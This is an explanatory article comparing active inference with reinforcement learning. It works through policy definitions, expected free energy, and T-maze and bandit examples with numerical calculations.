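# Active inference compared with reinforcement learning: plans as action sequences, and exploration as part of the objective

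## What problem do active inference and reinforcement learning both address?

Active inference and reinforcement learning (RL) both address how an agent should choose actions over time when it is unsure of the current state of the world or how the world will respond. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, or a program playing a game. RL belongs mainly to computer science, with roots in control theory and the psychology of learning. In RL, a good agent collects as much reward as it can. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, chiefly from Karl Friston and collaborators at University College London. In this account, an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects and prefers. Researchers apply both to the same tasks, and some proponents of active inference argue that it better handles the need to gather information before acting on it.

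### Acting in steps with incomplete knowledge

A doctor sees a patient who may have an infection. She can treat now, or order a test and treat tomorrow. The test won't treat the infection, but it may give her better information for choosing a treatment. Problems like this are sequential, meaning that an early action affects which later actions make sense.

The standard formal description is the Markov decision process (MDP). Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the finite version by a set of states s, a set of actions a, time steps running from 0 to a horizon T, probabilities for the starting state, transition probabilities P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and a reward R(s), which is a number the agent receives for being in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the route that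 led there. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the rewards still to come:

R(sₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂) + … + R(s at time T)

When a problem has no last step, RL researchers usually shrink each reward by a constant factor for each step it is delayed, so that the sum stays finite.

In an MDP the agent always sees the state. The doctor doesn't: she sees a test result. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers her case by adding a set of observations o and the probability P(o | s) of each observation in each state. The agent must then work back from what it sees to what is probably true. The result is its belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has seen and done. Bayes' rule says how to update a belief after taking action a and observing o:

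new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief, and the first factor reweights these probabilities by how likely the observation is in each state. Suppose the doctor thinks the patient is equally likely to be infected or not, and the test is right 80% of the time in either case. A positive result raises her belief in infection from 0.5 to 0.8.

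To apply the rule, an agent needs a generative model, meaning a joint probability distribution over states and observations for any given actions:

P(states, observations | actions) = P(s₁) × Πₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × Πₜ P(oₜ | sₜ)

The agent's model of the world may be wrong. It usually has far fewer states than the real environment (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024, *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*).

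### Putting a number on uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution p is:

H[p] = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), an 80/20 belief has 0.500 nats, and a certain belief has zero.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p:

D[q ‖ p] = Σ q(x) ln (q(x) / p(x))

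The KL divergence between two distributions q and p is never negative, is zero only when they are identical, and generally changes if q and p swap places. When the doctor's belief moves from 50/50 to 80/20, the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.193 nats.

Information gain is the average of that movement over all the observations the agent might get:

information gain = Σₒ P(o) × D[belief after o ‖ belief before]

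A negative test would shift the doctor's belief just as far in the other direction, so the test's information gain is 0.193 nats, which is also the expected drop in entropy (0.693 minus 0.500). The doctor can calculate this before ordering the test because it depends only on her model and current belief, so an agent can use information gain when planning. A perfect test would gain 0.693 nats, removing all her uncertainty. A doctor who was already certain would gain nothing from any test.

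### Reinforcement learning and its dilemma

People use the term RL loosely. For its comparison of the two frameworks, *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses the definition in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, that RL is learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The map is a state-action policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state (and at every time, if time matters). The agent isn't told which actions are good and has to find out by trying them. Model-based algorithms learn how the environment behaves and use this to plan, while model-free algorithms learn from experience which actions lead to reward, without predicting what the environment will do next.

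An agent that learns by trial faces the exploration-exploitation dilemma. It should repeat what has worked to collect reward, but to find out what works best, it has to try things that may turn out worse. If it only exploits, it can keep choosing a mediocre option forever, and if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned to collect reward. Da Costa and colleagues note that the dilemma arises whenever the agent's information is incomplete, whether because the state is hidden or because the agent still has to learn its model.

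The simplest RL remedy is randomness. An "ε-greedy" agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with small probability ε it takes a random one. Other methods add a bonus to the reward for actions or situations the agent knows little about. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a review article, draws the usual contrast with active inference: because RL optimises reward, it has no exploration mechanism of its own, and designers must add one. That is a fair description of ε-greedy learning, but it is much less obviously true of RL methods that operate on beliefs, which Sajid and colleagues acknowledge as an active area of research.

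### Active inference

Active inference starts from surprise, defined as −ln P(o), the negative log probability of an observation under the agent's generative model. An agent that keeps surprise low stays among the observations its model treats as normal for it. Computing P(o) exactly means summing over every hidden state that could have produced o, which is often too much work. The agent therefore minimises a stand-in, the variational free energy F of a trial belief Q:

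F = Σₛ Q(s) ln (Q(s) / P(o, s)) = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

This works because the divergence in the second form cannot be negative, so F is never less than the surprise and equals it exactly when Q is the correct Bayesian belief. Active inference describes perception as minimising F by adjusting Q. In the doctor's case, a positive test has probability 0.5 and so a surprise of 0.693 nats. If she ignores the result and stays at 50/50, F is 0.916. If she moves to 80/20, F drops to its minimum of 0.693.

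Variational free energy concerns observations the agent already has, so active inference uses a second quantity, the expected free energy, to evaluate plans by the observations they would lead to. A plan has a lower, and therefore better, expected free energy when its predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences more closely and when the agent stands to learn more from them.

Active inference represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, the preference prior, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. Sajid and colleagues stress that, unlike RL, active inference treats reward as one more observation, whose desirability depends on the agent and not on the environment. This difference is smaller than it sounds because, as Da Costa and colleagues note, one can read a log prior as a reward function and vice versa.

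An early active inference paper, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009), questioned whether RL or control theory is needed at all to explain well-adapted behaviour. Its simulated agents had a model of how they expected to move, and they acted to make their sensations fit it. One agent solved the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away to gather speed, without any term for reward, value or utility. The paper still had to specify where the car should end up, and did so with a probability distribution over desired states.

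That early version contained no drive to gather information. The paper reports that colleagues always objected that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. It answers that this works only until thirst or low blood sugar becomes surprising. It also concedes that seeking out expected sensations might seem to rule out exploration, and suggests random search as a way around this, but uses plain gradient descent.

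Information-seeking became part of active inference through the expected free energy. In *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), Friston, Francesco Rigoli and colleagues split that quantity into the expected log-preference of the outcomes, now often called pragmatic value, and the expected information gain, called epistemic value. In their account, the agent seeks information until there is none left to gain and then pursues the outcomes it prefers. They present this as a resolution of the exploration-exploitation dilemma.

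### The claim that active inference goes further

In an appendix on how active inference and RL relate, Da Costa and colleagues remark, without a theorem to support it, that traditional RL mostly relies on state-action policies, while active inference moves past them to "sequential policy optimisation". Here a "policy" is a sequence of future actions, such as "test, then treat". They say that scoring whole sequences drops the assumption that the same action is always best in a given state and allows for the order of actions to matter. Their main example is exploration, since exploring first and exploiting afterwards is clearly better than the reverse. They add that because expected free energy depends on beliefs, "exploration becomes an integral part of decision-making", unlike in traditional RL, where the agent optimises a reward function of states.

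*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an owl hunting a field mouse. If the owl knows where the mouse is, it should fly straight there, but if it doesn't, it should first climb to a vantage point and look. The mouse may be in the same spot in both cases, so the owl's best action depends on what it believes as well as on where the mouse is.

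The remark combines two claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that the agent chooses among sequences of actions instead of learning a rule from states to actions. The second is that the objective, the quantity a plan is supposed to optimise, includes information as well as reward in active inference. An agent could score whole action sequences by expected reward alone, and another could follow a rule that maps each belief to an action, with an information term in its objective. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other, and an agent could explore very well even if "beyond state-action policies" describes it poorly. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), by Da Costa, Samuel Tenka, Dominic Zhao and Sajid, restates the claim about the objective, describing active inference as removing the need for ad hoc exploration bonuses.

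### A maze with a cue

The two claims are easier to distinguish in a small task. The developers of pymdp, a Python library for active inference, trace the task to the 2015 paper on epistemic value. They describe it as a two-armed contextual bandit, a choice between two options whose chances of reward depend on a context the player may not know. In the version that Friston and FitzGerald's team used in 2016, a rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. Either the left or the right arm holds food, and the lower arm holds a cue that reveals which. The rat has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. The correct arm gives the rat food 98% of the time.

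In a slightly noisier maze, the prize is on the left or the right with probability 0.5 each, and the agent can go to either arm or to the cue.

| Where the agent goes | What it finds | Log-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Cue location | The prize side, with certainty | 0 |
| Arm on the prize side | A win with probability 0.9, a loss with probability 0.1 | +c for a win, −c for a loss |
| The other arm | A win with probability 0.1, a loss with probability 0.9 | +c for a win, −c for a loss |

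The two-move limit and the rule about arms still apply, so an agent that goes straight to an arm remains there for its second move. The agent knows all of these rules and probabilities but not which side the prize is on, so the task involves a hidden state and no learning of the model.

The preference scale, c, sets how strongly the agent prefers winning to losing. Log-preferences are logarithms of probabilities, so c determines how much more often the agent expects one outcome than another. The 2016 simulations used utilities of 3, −3 and 0, so c = 3. An agent with those preferences expects a win e³, or about 20, times as often as a neutral outcome, and about 400 times as often as a loss. With c = 1, the ratios are only about 2.7 and 7.4. Log-preferences and information are both measured in nats, so c also sets how much winning counts relative to gaining information.

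Going to the cue uses up a move and wins nothing in itself. The agent's objective determines whether it goes there first. The trip helps it win only if the form of its plan lets it choose left or right after seeing the cue.

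## What does each framework mean by a policy?

Researchers in both fields call an agent's plan a policy, but in reinforcement learning it is a rule covering every state, while in active inference it is a list of actions. Whether an agent can go left after one cue and right after the other depends on which kind of policy it has. The claim that active inference goes beyond state-action policies depends largely on what each kind can express.

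### A rule and a list

Da Costa and colleagues define a state-action policy Π as a function that takes an action a, a state s and a time t, and returns a probability:

Π(a | s, t), with Σₐ Π(a | s, t) = 1 for every state and time

A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state at each time step, so one can write it as a table with a row for each state, a column for each time step and an action in each cell. In a stationary policy all the columns are the same, so the notation can omit t.

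RL researchers often start from a stationary policy, a mapping from states to action probabilities that doesn't depend on time. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) have the agent learn a policy of this kind. Ignoring time is harmless in the problems they mainly consider, which have no deadline, because the future from a given state looks the same whenever the agent arrives there. With a deadline, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. An agent two steps from a small prize and ten steps from a large one should head for the large prize with fifteen steps left, and for the small one with five.

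An action sequence is a list (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …). Sajid and colleagues write it as u = π(τ), a function that returns an action u for each time step τ and doesn't take the state as an input. They note that the two kinds of policy are equivalent when only one action remains, since the agent then needs only an action for its present situation.

Da Costa and colleagues note in a remark that "policy" has different meanings in active inference and RL, and they use "action sequence" for the active inference meaning. Van Oostrum and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the word means something else in RL.

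"Policy" also has more than one meaning within active inference. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that know their own past actions from agents that don't. Agents that know them can use them to work out where they are, and their policies are plans for the future only. Much of the active inference literature assumes that agents lack this knowledge, so they also have to infer which action sequence they have been following. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes the standard scheme as treating action sequences as random variables. Unlike an RL agent, which has a policy, the agent in this scheme has beliefs about many policies. It works out how probable each sequence is, and then takes an action from the most probable one.

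### Options

RL has long had courses of action that last several steps. Da Costa and colleagues liken active inference's policies to "options", which Sutton and colleagues developed so that an agent could plan with units like "open the door" as well as single movements. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open. If the agent's hand misses the knob, the policy still gives an action for the state the agent is now in.

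A fixed action sequence is a rigid kind of option. Sutton and colleagues build one by chaining single actions together, and call the result a "classical macro-operator". To carry it out, the agent must know how many of the actions it has already taken, so its next action depends on what has happened since the option began, not only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues allow for this with "semi-Markov" options. Most options are not fixed sequences, because they can respond to what happens along the way.

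Options also let an RL agent act differently on two visits to the same state. This can happen even when the agent chooses options by state, and actions by state within each option, because it may be partway through a different option on its second visit. Sutton and colleagues made this point in 1999, well before the active inference papers that present such behaviour as a departure from RL.

### Counting what each form can express

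Take a problem with 4 actions, 3 steps and 5 states, and count the deterministic policies of each form.

| Form | The action depends on | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequence | time | 4³ = 64 |
| Stationary state-action policy | state | 4⁵ = 1,024 |
| Time-indexed state-action policy | state and time | 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824 |

Time-indexed policies include both action sequences and stationary policies. An action sequence is a time-indexed policy that takes the same action in every state at any given step, and a stationary policy is one that takes the same action at every step in any given state. The 64 action sequences and the 1,024 stationary policies have only four plans in common, the ones that repeat a single action throughout. Some action sequences can therefore do things that no stationary policy can.

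The figure of 1.07 billion overstates the difference in practice. If the agent knows its starting state, only one of the five first-step entries matters, which leaves 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) policies that can behave differently.

An agent can find the best policy without listing them all by using backward induction, a method that Da Costa and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. The agent starts from the last decision and finds the best action in every state it could be in. It then moves back one step and does the same, assuming that it will act on the choices it has already worked out. With 4 actions, 5 states and 3 steps, this problem takes 60 evaluations. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal from every state at every time, and that every optimal state-action policy can be found this way. The policy is time-indexed, so the standard theory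 of reward maximisation with a deadline already lets the best action in a state change over time.

### A task where a sequence wins

A narrow room has three squares in a row, with a door at square 1 and a key on square 3. The agent starts on square 1 and moves one square left or right at a time. It picks up the key when it reaches square 3 and opens the door by returning to square 1 with the key. The sequence "right, right, left, left" achieves this.

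A stationary policy that depends only on location fails because the agent has to cross square 2 in both directions. If the policy is to go right there, the agent picks up the key and then shuttles between squares 2 and 3 forever. If the policy is to go left, the agent never reaches the key. Randomising helps a little, since an agent that goes right from square 2 with probability p opens the door in four moves with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

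Adding the time step to the state fixes the policy, because the agent can then go right from square 2 on the second move and left on the fourth. Adding "has key" also works, since the agent can go right from square 2 without the key and left with it. The second fix is more robust if the agent sometimes slips and stays where it is. After a slip on the first move, an agent following the fixed sequence turns back at square 2 without the key, while an agent whose policy depends on location and "has key" takes one move longer.

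The failure comes from using location alone as the state. The state of an MDP has to include anything about the past that affects what happens next. Here that includes whether the agent has been to square 3, since arriving at square 1 opens the door only if it has.

### A task where a sequence loses

Now suppose the first move takes the agent into a left-hand or right-hand room, with probability 0.5 each. The agent can see which room it is in. To win, it must then choose "left" in the left-hand room or "right" in the right-hand room.

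The state-action policy "choose the action that matches the room" wins every time. The sequences "move, left" and "move, right" each win half the time, and picking between them at random is no better. With ten equally likely rooms and ten actions, the best sequence would win one time in ten.

The gap depends on how unpredictable the first move is. If the agent lands on the left 80% of the time, the best sequence wins 80% of the time, and if it always lands on the left, there is no gap. When the agent knows its starting state and nothing is random, a deterministic policy produces one list of actions, which the agent could write down in advance. That is why a sequence was good enough in the room with the key.

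In practice, active inference agents usually replan as they act instead of following one sequence to the end. Sajid and colleagues compare this to model predictive control, an engineering method that searches over action sequences again at every time step. An agent that replans after landing would see the room and win every time. But replanning does not change the value the agent gave the first move beforehand. If it scored fixed sequences by their chance of winning, it would score the random move at 50% and choose an alternative that wins 70% of the time.

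RL researchers who score action sequences face a related problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), the agent learns a value for a state and a sequence of several actions, whereas standard methods learn a value for a state and a single action. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, analyse what goes wrong when such an agent learns from recordings of another agent that could react as it went. Suppose the recorded agent looked at the room before choosing. The sequence "move, left" then appears only when that agent had landed on the left, so the sequence always wins. A learner would give it a value of 1, although an agent that followed it blindly would win only half the time.

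Li and colleagues work out how large this error can get. Their algorithm still scores long sequences, because this passes information about distant rewards back more quickly. But the agent commits to only a short part of a sequence at a time, so it can react. The algorithm outperformed every method they compared it with on the six hardest environments of OGBench, a benchmark of long tasks that agents learn from recorded data.

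### When the same state calls for different actions

Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, argue that active inference goes beyond "fixed state-action policies", where the agent takes the same action whenever it is in a given state. Their example is an agent called Bob, who chooses between eating and sleeping, and has to infer from feeling hungry or fed whether his stomach is full. Even if Bob expects his stomach to be in the same state at two different times, he can plan a different action for each. Champion and colleagues stress that the choice of action can depend on beliefs about hidden states.

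They direct the contrast at most of the model-free RL literature, and add that a "state" in that literature is something the agent observes, so it is closer to an observation in active inference. That narrows the claim a lot. Two situations that look the same to the agent may need different actions because they differ in something it can't see or has forgotten, as with the key.

So the statement that the same action need not be best in the same state is correct as a criticism of stationary policies whose state leaves out something relevant, such as a key, a deadline or what the agent has learned. It is not an advantage over policies that take the missing thing into account:

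- A time-indexed policy can give different actions in the same state at different times. Da Costa and colleagues put time into their own definition of a state-action policy, so it never made the assumption that they credit active inference with relaxing.
- A history-based policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Sutton and colleagues describe such policies, which they call nonstationary, as part of the ordinary RL framework.
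- A belief-based policy gives an action for each belief. If the patient really is infected, the doctor might order a test while her belief is at 0.5 and treat once it reaches 0.8. Some RL algorithms work this way, and Sajid and colleagues call it crucial for exploration because uncertainty belongs to a belief about hidden states, and not to the states themselves.

Ordinary active inference agents also follow policies in the RL sense. In the standard scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe for fully observed problems, the agent scores every action sequence from its current state and gives better-scoring sequences more probability. For each action, it then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that begin with that action, and takes the action with the largest total. Apart from ties, its choice depends only on the current state and the steps remaining, so the agent follows a time-indexed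 state-action policy, even though it never writes the policy out as a table. When the state is hidden, the same procedure maps beliefs to actions.

Sajid and colleagues might object that an active inference agent's prior probabilities for action sequences change with each new observation, which they regard as a key distinction from standard Bayesian RL. The two agents do calculate differently. But a belief-based policy also gives a new action when an observation changes the belief, so someone watching the agents could not tell them apart by this feature alone.

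Some active inference researchers have explicitly adopted the RL form of a policy. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) rewrites expected free energy for state-action mappings, adding a term that penalises a policy for departing from the agent's prior over actions in each state. Da Costa and colleagues translate sophisticated inference, the recursive version of active inference, into "the language of state-action policies", with a best action for every state at every time step. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* notes that recent algorithms have come much closer to RL's notion of a policy.

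### Todorov's agents choose transitions

Da Costa and colleagues also compare sequential policy optimisation with a class of decision problems that Todorov devised in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* to make RL easier to compute. In these problems, the agent directly picks the probabilities of the next state, whereas in an ordinary MDP it picks an action from a list and the environment determines those probabilities.

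The environment has "passive dynamics" p(x′ | x), the probabilities of moving from state x to state x′ if the agent does nothing. The agent replaces them with a distribution u(x′ | x) of its choice, and at each step pays

q(x) + D[u(· | x) ‖ p(· | x)]

Here q(x) is the penalty for being in state x, and the KL divergence is the penalty for changing the passive dynamics, which are how the system would otherwise behave. The agent must give zero probability to any move that is impossible under the passive dynamics, so it can't jump straight to its goal.

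Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, illustrates this with a coin that is fair if the agent leaves it alone. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0, so doing nothing gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes that cost but adds a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total of 0.380 in average cost plus divergence.

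The general solution has a simple form. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. The best distribution weights each possible move by the desirability of where it leads:

u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / Σ p(y | x) z(y), summing over all next states y

Substituting this back gives z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′). This equation is linear in z, so the agent can solve a set of linear equations instead of searching over actions. Todorov used the method to approximate shortest paths through a network of 190,914 internet routers, and it ran about five times faster than dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction.

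The optimal u* is a state-action policy whose actions are probability distributions, so the comparison doesn't support the idea of going beyond state-action policies. This policy depends on the current state x, and in the version with a deadline, z also depends on time. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which builds on the same formulation, calls the agent's chosen distribution over next states its "decision policy", π(· | sₜ).

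Todorov's method resembles active inference in its cost. For the coin, minimising Todorov's total cost is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the agent's distribution and a target of 27% heads and 73% tails. An active inference agent likewise prefers plans whose predicted outcomes diverge least from its preference prior.

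## How does expected free energy score a plan, and why does exploration follow from it?

In the maze with the cue, every fixed list of moves satisfies the agent's preferences equally well, so the information part of expected free energy determines that the agent goes to the cue first.

### One step of one plan

Take one action sequence and one future time step. Starting from its present belief, the agent runs its model forwards, assuming that it will carry out the sequence, and works out three distributions:

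- Q(s), the probability of each hidden state at that step
- Q(o) = Σₛ P(o | s) Q(s), the probability of each observation
- Q(s | o), the belief it would hold about the state after observing o

Write Pref(o) for the preference prior. The expected free energy of the step is

G = E[ln Q(s) − ln Q(s | o) − ln Pref(o)]

E means the average over all pairs of state and observation, with each pair weighted by its probability Q(s) P(o | s). A plan with a lower G is better.

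Sajid and colleagues get this formula from the variational free energy by averaging over observations the agent has not yet made and replacing the model's own probability of an observation with the preference prior. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) gets the same score by adding information-seeking terms to the agent's prior beliefs. Whether either route counts as a derivation is a separate question.

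The formula splits in two ways. For the first, average ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s) over states and observations. The result is the information gain, which enters G with a minus sign, so

G = −(expected log-preference) − (information gain)

or minus pragmatic value minus epistemic value.

The other split needs Bayes' rule, Q(s | o) = P(o | s) Q(s) / Q(o). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln Q(s) − ln Q(s | o) = ln Q(o) − ln P(o | s)

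Substituting the right-hand side into G and collecting terms gives

G = D[Q(o) ‖ Pref(o)] + Σₛ Q(s) H[P(o | s)]

The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations lie from the preferred ones. The remaining term is the ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the equality for a whole plan at once, though one line of their appendix is missing a minus sign in front of ln p(o | s).

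*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with a grid of five rooms, one of which gives noisy observations. An active inference agent would take a longer route to its goal to avoid that room.

We can check this numerically in the maze with c = 3. The four possible outcomes are the cue pointing left, the cue pointing right, a win and a loss, with log-preferences of 0, 0, 3 and −3. To turn these into a probability distribution, the agent exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum, 22.14. This lowers every log-preference by ln 22.14, or 3.097.

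| One step, before the agent knows the prize side | Cue | Either arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value | −3.097 | −3.097 |
| Epistemic value | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| G from these two | 2.404 | 2.729 |
| Risk | 2.404 | 2.404 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.325 |
| G from these two | 2.404 | 2.729 |

The cue reveals the prize side, so it gives ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information. A win or a loss in an arm is also 50/50 in advance, but 0.325 nats of uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the side, because the arms pay out correctly only 90% of the time. An arm therefore gives 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information. This is 0.325 nats less than the cue gives, and in the risk-and-ambiguity form the whole difference is ambiguity.

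The sum of risk and ambiguity also contains the information gain, though it is harder to see there. Information gain equals the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) places the first entropy in the risk and the second in the ambiguity. An agent that minimised only the risk would therefore keep only the first. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) describes this as "KL control", which penalises divergence from preferred outcomes, much as Todorov's agents are penalised for diverging from their passive dynamics.

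The two forms of G agree only if the agent updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. Suppose the doctor is too cautious, and would move from 0.5 to only 0.7 after a positive test or 0.3 after a negative one, when the correct beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio of her new belief to her old one, averaged over the results she expects, is then 0.167 nats instead of 0.193. The missing 0.026 nats is the KL divergence of the correct belief from her cautious one. Risk and ambiguity don't use the updated belief, so they would still add up to the exact score. Sajid and colleagues' derivation has an inequality sign where they swap one updated belief for another.

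Researchers also disagree about whether the preference prior covers hidden states or observations. Da Costa and colleagues attach preferences to hidden states, so their risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred states. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, this choice does not change the information term. In the maze, preferences are over observations, because the agent prefers to see a win.

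### When the agent doesn't know the odds

The rat knows how often each arm pays. Many agents have to learn that, and an observation can then teach them about the model as well as about the present state. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, add the expected information about the model's parameters to the score:

G = −(expected log-preference) − (information about states) − (information about parameters)

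In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) call the extra term novelty and subtract it from the sum of risk and ambiguity. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) also counts information about both hidden states and parameters.

To calculate novelty, an agent needs a belief about probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses this distribution for the matrix that links states to observations. In practice, the distribution is a set of counts, one for each outcome. The agent estimates an outcome's probability as its count divided by the total, and adds one to the count each time it sees that outcome.

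Consider a machine that either pays or doesn't. The novelty of one more try depends on how much experience the counts represent:

| Counts (paid, didn't pay) | Estimated chance of paying | Novelty of the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 0.193 nats |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.048 nats |
| 50, 50 | 50% | 0.005 nats |

In every row, the next result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. With counts of 1 and 1, 0.193 of that comes from ignorance of the odds, which trying the machine reduces. The remaining 0.500 is noise that more trials can't remove. With counts of 50 and 50, almost all of the entropy is noise. When the counts are large and equal, the novelty is roughly 1/(2n), where n is their total.

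When the agent can't see which state it was in, it adds fractional counts. For example, if it is 70% sure it was in a particular state when it saw an outcome, it adds 0.7 to the count for that state and outcome. Van Oostrum and colleagues point out that this is an approximation, because the exact belief about the parameters is no longer a Dirichlet distribution.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a rat that chooses between two arms, once per trial, for 32 trials. The safe arm always gives a small reward, with a log-preference of 2. The risky arm gives either a large reward (log-preference 4) or nothing (−2), and the rat doesn't know how often it gives the reward. When the true chance of the large reward was 50%, the rat tried the risky arm at first and switched to the safe one after about ten trials. When it was 75%, the rat kept choosing the risky arm, which is then better on average.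 With the novelty term removed and the chance still at 75%, a rat with little randomness in its choices never found out that the risky arm was better, and a rat that chose very randomly found out slowly, by accident.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. At even odds, the average log-preference is 1 for the risky arm and 2 for the safe arm. A result with two possible outcomes can provide at most 0.693 nats of information, so exact novelty could not close that gap, and the rat should have preferred the safe arm from the start. The simulated novelty was presumably larger than the exact information gain, perhaps because the software approximates it, and approximations tend to be poor for counts as small as the starting counts of 0.25 each.

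### From scores to an action

Scoring is one stage of a loop that the agent repeats at every time step. Rangarajan and Rao set it out for the case where the model is known:

1. Update the belief about the present state from the latest observation.
2. For every action sequence up to the planning horizon, predict the states and observations at each future step.
3. Calculate G for each step, and add up the steps to get a total for the sequence.
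4. Turn the totals into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each sequence's probability proportional to exp(−G).
5. Add up these probabilities by first action, and take one action, either by sampling from the totals or by picking the largest.
6. Observe what happens, discard the rest of the plan, and start again.

Many versions multiply G by a number called the precision before applying the softmax. High precision makes the agent almost always choose the best-scoring plan, and low precision makes its choices close to random. Low precision therefore adds random exploration, separate from the exploration that comes from the information terms in G. Schwartenbeck and colleagues used low precision to create their very random rat.

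### Scoring the maze

The rat starts at the centre and has two moves. It believes the prize is equally likely to be on either side. From here on, the scores omit the constant of 3.097 per step, which is the same for every sequence and so can't affect the choice.

The pragmatic value of every fixed sequence is then zero. A visit to the cue has a log-preference of 0. Before the rat sees the cue, it considers each arm equally likely to win or lose, so an arm's average log-preference is 0.5 × c − 0.5 × c = 0. The same is true of "cue, then left", because that sequence goes left whatever the cue shows and so wins half the time. Since pragmatic value is the same for every sequence, their ranking depends only on expected information gain.

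| Sequence | Information at step 1 | Information at step 2 | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, cue | 0.693 | 0.693 | −1.386 |
| Cue, then left (or right) | 0.693 | 0.368 | −1.061 |
| Left, stay (or right, stay) | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.736 |

Every sequence that begins with the cue scores better than every sequence that begins with an arm, so an agent that picks the best-scoring sequence goes to the cue first.

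An agent that samples its plan is less reliable. With three actions and two moves, it lists nine sequences, but the three that begin with "left" have the same outcome because the agent can't leave the arm. Adding up the softmax probabilities by first move gives the cue 44% and each arm 28%. Removing the duplicates would raise the cue's share to 70%, so the agent's behaviour depends on how many equivalent sequences it lists. It also depends on precision. With the duplicates kept, the agent goes to the cue 97% of the time at a precision of 8, but only 35% of the time, barely more than chance, at a precision of 1/8.

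Suppose the rat goes to the cue and sees that the prize is on the left. It replans with one move remaining. Going left has an expected log-preference of 0.9c − 0.1c = 0.8c, going right has −0.8c, and staying at the cue has 0. None of these moves would give it new information, so the expected free energy of each is its expected log-preference with the sign reversed. If the rat takes the best-scoring move, it goes left. If it samples a move at a precision of 1, it goes left 61% of the time when c = 1 and 91% when c = 3.

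### The same information twice

The total for "cue, then left" counts 0.693 nats of information from the cue and another 0.368 from the arm. The rat cannot learn that much about the prize side, because it started with only 0.693 nats of uncertainty and the cue removes all of it. The error comes from scoring each step separately. At the second step, the rat calculates the arm's information gain from a 50/50 belief, as if it had not just visited the cue.

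Van Oostrum and colleagues give the exact definition, which scores the whole path of future observations together, and describe the sum over steps as an approximation that people often make in practice. Their own worked example shows its effect. In their version of the T-maze, the most probable of the 16 sequences is to go to the cue and then to the cue again, at 0.091. That is about four times as probable as waiting at the centre twice (0.022), and a factor of four is what an agent gets from counting ln 2 twice. (The table also gives "right arm, centre" and "right arm, right arm" different probabilities, although the text says that a rat in an arm stays there. The figures seem to come from a maze that the rat can move around freely.)

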